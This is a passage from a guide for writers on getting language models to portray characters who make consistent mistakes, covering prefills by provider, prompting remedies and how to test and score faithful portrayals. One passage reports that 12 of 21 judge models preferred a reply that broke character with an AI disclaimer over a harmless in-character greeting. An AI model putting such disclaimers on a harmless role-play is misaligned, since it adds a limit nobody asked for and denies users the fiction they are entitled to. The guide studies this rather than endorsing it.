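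The easiest solution is to keep the reply short. If Raphael says "Three hundred and fifty-one. No, wait," the writer can delete "No, wait" and everything after it, then use the rest as a longer prefill. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, describes the same procedure for finishing replies that stopped at a length limit. However, repeating these cuts until the model stops correcting the mistake can leave a scene that is mostly the writer's own work, and it may then be quicker to write Raphael's line by hand.

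Characters also don't reliably defend a prefilled claim when someone objects to it. In the challenge test, the historical characters' false claims were prefilled, yet after ordinary fine-tuning, Llama's characters defended only about 14 percent of them. The writer can prefill the next reply too, for example with "I'm sure, because," and let the model continue Darwin's argument for the aether. This keeps Darwin from retracting the claim immediately, but he may still do so in the next sentence, and the writer will need another prefill for every new objection.

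Reasoning models pose a different difficulty because they work through a request in a separate passage before writing the visible reply. By the time such a model reaches "seven take away two is," it may already have worked out that the answer is 251. It then has to reconcile a correct solution with an incorrect opening, and it might do so by having Raphael notice his mistake. This risk is plausible rather than measured, but o1's near-perfect score when playing a weak pupil is a reason to take it seriously.

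Some services avoid the conflict by not allowing prefilling and thinking together. Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode*, a guide to prefilling its Qwen models, says they don't support it in thinking mode. In 2025, Anthropic likewise offered prefilling only with extended thinking off. Where a service allows both, the lowest reasoning setting is the one to try first.

### Which providers accept a prefill

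Support for prefilling varies widely. Anthropic, which once promoted it most actively, has withdrawn it from its newer models. The table shows support as of late 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| Provider | Does it accept a prefill? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only on models older than Claude 4.6, such as Haiku 4.5 | Newer models return an error |
| Moonshot AI | Yes, including on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reasoning is on by default |
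| Alibaba Cloud | Yes, on many Qwen models (February 2026) | Reasoning must be off |
| Mistral AI | Yes | The returned text includes the prefill |
| OpenAI | Apparently not, according to users of its developer forum | The model starts a new reply |

Of the models Anthropic lists as current, only Haiku 4.5 is old enough to accept a prefill. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, prefilling can cause an error on its successor, Haiku 5.5, and the company plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. Reasoning is also harder to avoid on the newest models. It is always on for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and at its default setting Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply. Users can turn off the reasoning that comes before a reply on Sonnet 5.5, so it may be a better choice for a character who shouldn't think things through.

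Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to put instructions in the system prompt instead of prefilling. Its page *Increase output consistency* used to recommend a prefilled name tag for characters but now recommends describing the role and listing likely situations with suitable replies. For Raphael, the list could include his replies when a teacher asks whether he is sure ("Yeah, I did all of them") and when she gives him a vague hint ("I think it's right"). This advice is for business chatbots, so its value for mistaken characters is untested.

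Claude users can still write complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation. A writer could add two finished exchanges in which Raphael gets 26 for 52 − 38 and 321 for 431 − 150, then ask for 325 − 74. This gives the model a record of his mistakes, although it has to begin the new answer itself. A writer could also quote the start of Raphael's sentence in the request and ask the model to continue it, as Anthropic suggests for interrupted replies. The words are then part of an instruction, so the model may restart the sentence or comment on it.

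OpenAI's support for prefilling is less certain because the evidence comes from users. In *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a forum thread about GPT-4o, one person says that the service treats a final assistant message as part of the history and has no way to continue it. In *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a user tried sending "Continue" as a user message instead and got inconsistent results.

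A prefill can fail without causing an error, even with an open model. In *Partial Mode Support*, the user bibibi12345 reported that the formatting code published with Kimi K3 starts a blank message instead of continuing the last one, although Moonshot AI's own service supports prefilling. A simple check is to prefill half a sentence, such as "My dog is called Biscuit and he is older than". If the reply doesn't begin with something like "me," the model probably isn't continuing the text.

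Moonshot AI also provides a separate field for a character's name, which becomes part of the prefill. Its example is Kelsier, a doctor in the video game *Arknights*. The name should help the model keep track of who is speaking, but as with "Pike:", the model still has to come up with the whole mistake itself.

### Naming the mistake and showing the voice

The easiest of the other remedies, with or without a prefill, is to state the exact misconception, such as "Raphael always takes the smaller digit from the larger." Senthil Kumar and colleagues used a detailed prompt that made most of their weak pupils less accurate, but it listed general habits such as carelessness, so the result is better evidence for adding detail in general than for naming one faulty rule.

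An exact rule can still fail, as Raphael's sometimes did in the classroom role-plays. Nobody seems to have compared an exact rule with a vague description of the same pupil, but the rule takes only a sentence to write, so there is little reason to leave it out.

It may also help to write the rule as something the character does. Anthropic advises controlling the format of Claude's responses by telling it what to do instead of what not to do. By analogy, "In the tens column, he takes 2 from 7 and writes 5" should be safer than "He doesn't know how to borrow," which mentions the correct method. The advice is about formatting, so a writer would need to test whether it works for arithmetic.

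Samples of a character's speech can set the character's tone but may not preserve the character's mistakes. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and Moonshot AI recommends including quotations from the character, but neither claims that examples preserve mistakes. The evidence that they do is poor, since a worked example of a mistake made some weak math pupils more accurate, and real transcripts had mixed effects on simulated children. A sample is therefore a good way to make Raphael sound eight years old, but the exact rule for his mistakes should accompany it.

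Moonshot AI suggests inserting the character's description again after many rounds of conversation, especially once the model starts to drift out of character. This reminder should include the misconception as well as the personality, because the model can keep Raphael cheerful and childlike but make fewer of his subtraction mistakes.

### Plain text, revision and further training

With an open model, a writer can leave out the chat template and give a tuned model the same kind of document they would give a base model. Raphael's words are then no longer part of the assistant's turn. Leaving out the template helped tuned models somewhat in the Psych-201 experiments, though the base models still did better.

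A tuned model keeps what it learned in post-training even when the template is removed. text-davinci-003 usually gave people like Ms. Huang the exact answer even when it was only completing a plain record. Most online services also apply the template automatically, so removing it generally requires access to the model's weights.

Asking the model to revise its own answer can have a much larger effect. This self-refinement sharply reduced the weak math pupil's accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, but barely changed it with four of the other five models. Repeated revision could also turn a character into a caricature.

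A revision request should give the model a specific target. "Make sure he reaches 351 by his own rule and doesn't correct himself" is better than "Make him worse at math." Each reply has to be written at least twice, which matters little for a short story but adds up in a game with thousands of lines. The revising model may also correct the mistake, so the writer should keep the first draft.

Further training has the strongest evidence, at least for false beliefs, but the kind of training matters. Open Character Training made historical characters far more likely to defend such beliefs than training on 300 in-character answers did. A writer who trains a model should include scenes in which the character is wrong, faces an objection and responds in character.

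The table ranks the remedies by strength of evidence, strongest first. None of the evidence comes from tests of mistaken characters in ordinary stories, and the order of the middle rows is a judgment call.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Character training | Large gains in defending false beliefs, in conversations with historical characters | Highest, with separate training for each character |
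| Revision | Large drops in a weak pupil's accuracy with two models, and little change with four | At least two rounds of writing per reply |
| Naming the exact misconception | Used in classroom role-play, where stronger models followed it better | A sentence or two |
| Plain text without the template | Modest help in predicting people, but tuned models remain worse than base models | Small, but requires an open model |
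| Samples of speech | Good for voice by developers' accounts, mixed for mistakes | A short passage |
| Prefilling | Inferred from research on tokens, with no test on mistaken characters | A few words per reply, where the provider allows it |

A writer should try the easiest methods first, starting with a prompt that gives the exact misconception and a short sample of the character's speech, at the lowest reasoning setting. If the character still gets things right, the writer can test a prefill that runs just past the choice of method, which takes only a minute, and then try revision if that fails. Character training makes sense for a character like the lead in a long game, who has to stay wrong through hundreds of conversations that no writer will see in advance.

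## Testing whether the portrayal is faithful

A writer can test whether a model keeps a character's mistakes by giving the character many chances to make them and comparing the replies with a list written in advance. The steps below come from research on simulated pupils and on predicting people's choices. Applying them to fiction is an inference, but none of them requires a classroom setting.

### Writing the answer key first

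A fluent reply can make almost any mistake seem in character, so the test writer should decide which mistakes fit the character before generating any replies. For each test item, the answer key should give the reply the character would make and one that would break the portrayal.

Xu and colleagues' profile of Raphael is a good guide for testing because it covers what he can do as well as what he can't. He answers 18 − 9 at once and can explain carrying in addition, but he doesn't know how to check a subtraction by adding. If a teacher asks him to take a larger number from a smaller one, he says he can't do it. A test made up only of subtractions that need borrowing would miss a portrayal in which Raphael can't subtract at all.

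Other characters need different keys. Sheriff Pike could arrest the right man for a bad reason, so his key should include the faulty inference as well as the name. A character guessing the melting point of aluminum has no single expected answer, so that key should include a plausible range and how widely the guesses should spread over repeated runs.

### Running the pair

The base model and its tuned version should each write the scene twice, once as a raw completion and once in the chat template. Comparing the two models in the same format shows the effect of tuning, and comparing one model's two scenes shows how much the format matters. All four conditions should use the same test items, facts about the character and randomness setting. If a mistake is prefilled in one condition, it should be prefilled in all of them.

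Each model also needs a control with no character. The tuned model can be given a direct request for the answers, and the base model a page of correctly solved sums that ends with an unfinished one. These runs show which items each model can solve when it isn't portraying someone who makes mistakes.

Some of the items should come up in conversation, because isolated questions tend to make a portrayal look better than it is. When the model writes the character's earlier replies, a scripted question may stop making sense. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 adjust the teacher's lines when this happened, and told it not to add hints or corrections. In a small test, the writer can adjust the lines by hand.

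### Scoring the replies

Five things are worth counting separately: whether the reply attempts the question, whether the answer is right, whether a wrong answer is the expected one, whether anyone corrects it or adds a disclaimer, and whether the character stands by it when someone objects. A short program can check the first three if the answers are numbers.

The objections should include a bare "that's wrong," some irrelevant advice, and an explanation of borrowing. If Raphael follows the explanation, the tester should then give him another subtraction problem to see whether he returns to his own rule.

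*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* offers useful categories for a pupil's replies to feedback: defending the answer with a reason, repeating it without one, becoming confused, moving to a different wrong answer, or switching to the correct one. When pupils played by Qwen3-4B switched to the correct answer, they usually gave a sensible explanation that referred to the feedback, even when the feedback addressed a misconception they didn't have. A well-explained switch can therefore still be an unfaithful portrayal.

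The teacher should also question some of Raphael's correct answers. As with Darwin, a low defend rate for mistakes is more informative if the character defends his correct answers.

### An invented example with 100 sums

Suppose a writer gives Raphael 100 subtractions. His rule gives the right answer on the 40 that need no borrowing and one particular wrong answer on each of the 60 that do. A faithful Raphael gets the 40 right and, on each of the other 60, gives the wrong answer his rule produces. These figures are invented.

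| | Answer key | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 40 | 79 | 40 |
| Correct on the 40 sums without borrowing | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Correct on the 60 sums with borrowing | 0 | 39 | 24 |
| Raphael's own wrong answer | 60 | 21 | 2 |
| Some other wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Replies that match the key | 100 | 61 | 18 |

Model B has exactly the right error rate, so a test that counted only errors would pass it and reject Model A. But Model B errs at random, so its Raphael would seem to a reader to be guessing. It misses 24 easy sums that Raphael can do, solves 24 that he can't, and gives the answer he would give on only two borrowing problems, by chance.

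Model A isn't faithful either, since it borrows correctly on 39 sums. But whenever it makes a mistake, it makes the mistake Raphael would make, so the writer can use those answers. A prefill that extends past the choice of method might produce more of these mistakes. It's hard to see what would help Model B.

### How often models pass on error rate alone

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write real pupils' next replies in online math tutoring. GPT-4.1, given a simple instruction to behave like a student, matched the pupil on whether the answer was right 59 percent of the time. Much of that agreement came from the fact that both the model and the pupils answered correctly most of the time. When the pupil was wrong, the model made the same error 2 percent of the time.

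The 2 percent figure overstates the difficulty for a writer who can specify the mistake, because predicting a stranger's next mistake is very hard. But even when Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same conversation, including the pupil's errors, it reproduced only 19 percent of those errors.

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) also studied math tutoring and compared errors in more detail. They labeled each error by the type of knowledge involved, its stage in the solution, and its cause. One real pupil forgot to multiply the 4 and expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. A model prompted to play that pupil gave the correct 3n − 12 with each of four ordinary prompting methods. Across two collections of conversations, these methods produced no error on 82 to 93 percent of the turns where the real pupil made one.

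Jiang and colleagues' system instead predicts, in the third person, where a pupil will go wrong, then writes a reply that fits the prediction. It gave the answer 3n − 4. In one collection, it reproduced 31.5 percent of the pupils' errors with all three labels matching. Removing the prediction step cut this to 9.9 percent but raised overall agreement with the pupils on whether a reply was correct, incorrect or neither. Most turns contained a correct answer or no math, so a model could score well on overall agreement while missing most of the mistakes.

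Counting only the expected mistakes can mislead in the other direction. In the second collection, the full system reproduced 56.5 percent of the real errors, but it was wrong too often. Its combined score implies that only about a quarter of its errors matched a real one. The labels are also broad enough for two different mistakes to share all three, so for a character like Raphael it's better to check the exact answer.

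### How many items are enough

Model A's 79 correct answers depend partly on which sums the writer happened to choose. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the proportion correct, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p at 0.79 and n at 100, it runs from 70 to 86 percent.

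Raphael's 40 percent is far outside the interval, so the test shows that Model A is too accurate. The test can't reliably rank Model A against a model that scored 74 on a different set of 100 sums, because near this level two such scores have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If both models answer the same sums, the writer can examine those where only one model followed the key, which often reveals smaller differences.

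In the test by Senthil Kumar and colleagues, the weak math pupils played by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both averaged 79.3 percent on 100 questions. These matching averages don't show that the two models are equally accurate in general. The researchers ran the questions three times, which reduces the effect of chance in individual replies but not in the choice of questions.

Smaller tests give much less certain results. With 16 of 20 items correct, the confidence interval runs from 58 to 92 percent. Counts that use only some of the items are also less certain. Model A made Raphael's mistake on 21 of the 60 borrowing problems, or 35 percent, with an interval of 24 to 48 percent. Estimating a score near 79 percent to within about four points takes roughly 400 items. Ten replies from one conversation also provide less information than ten from separate scenes, because one early slip can affect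 all the later replies.

### Results that look like incompetence

A base model may continue the text without answering the question. Suppose 30 of its 100 continuations start a new chapter, 28 give the right answer and 42 give a wrong one. Counting the new chapters as errors gives an error rate of 72 percent, but the rate among the 70 attempted answers is 60 percent. The writer should report both how many continuations attempt an answer and how many of those are wrong, because a model that needs many retries is inconvenient to use even if its mistakes suit the character.

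The layout of the prompt can cause off-topic replies. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured formatting from their game prompts, base models assigned very little probability to any of the valid decisions. A writer who sees many off-topic replies should fix the prompt before drawing conclusions about the model.

Hesitant speech can also be mistaken for incompetence. When o1 played a weak pupil, it scored well on Degree of Contrast even though 99 percent of its answers were right. To avoid this mistake, scorers can first copy out only the calculations or claims, without the "um"s and apologies, and check them against the answer key.

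Some models make mistakes in character because they can't do any better, and testing them without a character reveals this. Under the basic prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored similarly when playing weak math pupils. Without a character, GPT-3.5-turbo did hardly any better, while Claude got almost everything right, so only Claude's errors came mainly from the role.

The comparison should go item by item. A mistake counts as portrayal only if the model usually solves the same item in the control. A writer may still use a mistake that comes from inability, such as one made by a model trained only on old text, but can't expect the model to stop making it when the character learns better.

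### When a model does the scoring

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers often have another model judge them. When a character is meant to be mistaken, the judge may grade replies by what is true instead of by the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the correct answers in a quiz key with false ones. The judge should then have marked a reply that matched the false key as correct.

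GPT-4o accepted 60 to 80 percent of these replies, depending on the question set, when the false answer was plausible. It accepted only 14 to 43 percent when the false answer was a random one of the same type, such as another person's name. In one case, the answer key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected the matching reply on the ground that the answer should be Shere Khan. GPT-5 accepted more than 98 percent of both kinds.

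A judge can also accept a correct answer when the key requires a wrong one. On science questions with a plausible false key, Qwen2.5-72B failed to reject the true answer 59 percent of the time. A judge like that could pass a Raphael who correctly answered 251 when the key said 351, and the writer would miss the failure they were looking for.

Telling GPT-4o to use only the answer key helped a little. On one set of questions, false keys lowered its accuracy by 13 points when the false answers were plausible and by 37 when they were random. The instruction reduced these losses to 11 and 23 points. Asking it to reason first reduced the loss for plausible answers to 8 points but increased the loss for random ones to 40. These were quiz questions rather than scenes. A character's mistakes are usually plausible, so the figures for plausible answers are probably the better guide, and a recent judge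 model should be able to do simple matching.

Judging what kind of mistake a pupil made is harder than detecting one. Jiang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's labels with those of three people, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.80 for whether a pupil had made an error, but only 0.60 to 0.69 for the error's type, place and cause. The people agreed with one another only slightly better on these, at 0.66 to 0.73, so part of the difficulty comes from the categories themselves.

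The wording of the judge's task also matters. Xu and colleagues told their judges to assess fit with the pupil's profile "rather than general correctness," and warned that a factually correct reply could still violate that profile. Asking which reply is better can give misleading results. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, and one reply plays along while the other explains that it comes from an AI. All six people who chose a winner preferred the in-character reply, but 12 of 21 models preferred the disclaimer, although most of the 21 rated the in-character reply as more creative. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether models could tell which character was speaking and concluded that they weren't yet ready to judge role-play.

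Before relying on a judge, a writer can test it on about 20 replies with known scores, including replies that make the expected mistake, make a different mistake or give the correct answer. If the judge marks down the expected mistake or passes the correct answer, the writer needs another judge or a simple text search.

A person should still read a random sample of replies from every model and layout, without knowing which is which. The sample should include replies that passed, since a judge that favors correct answers will wrongly pass some of them. Even if fifty replies contain no scoring errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 percent. Reading also catches problems that the key doesn't cover, such as a Raphael who reaches 351 by his own rule but explains it like a professor.
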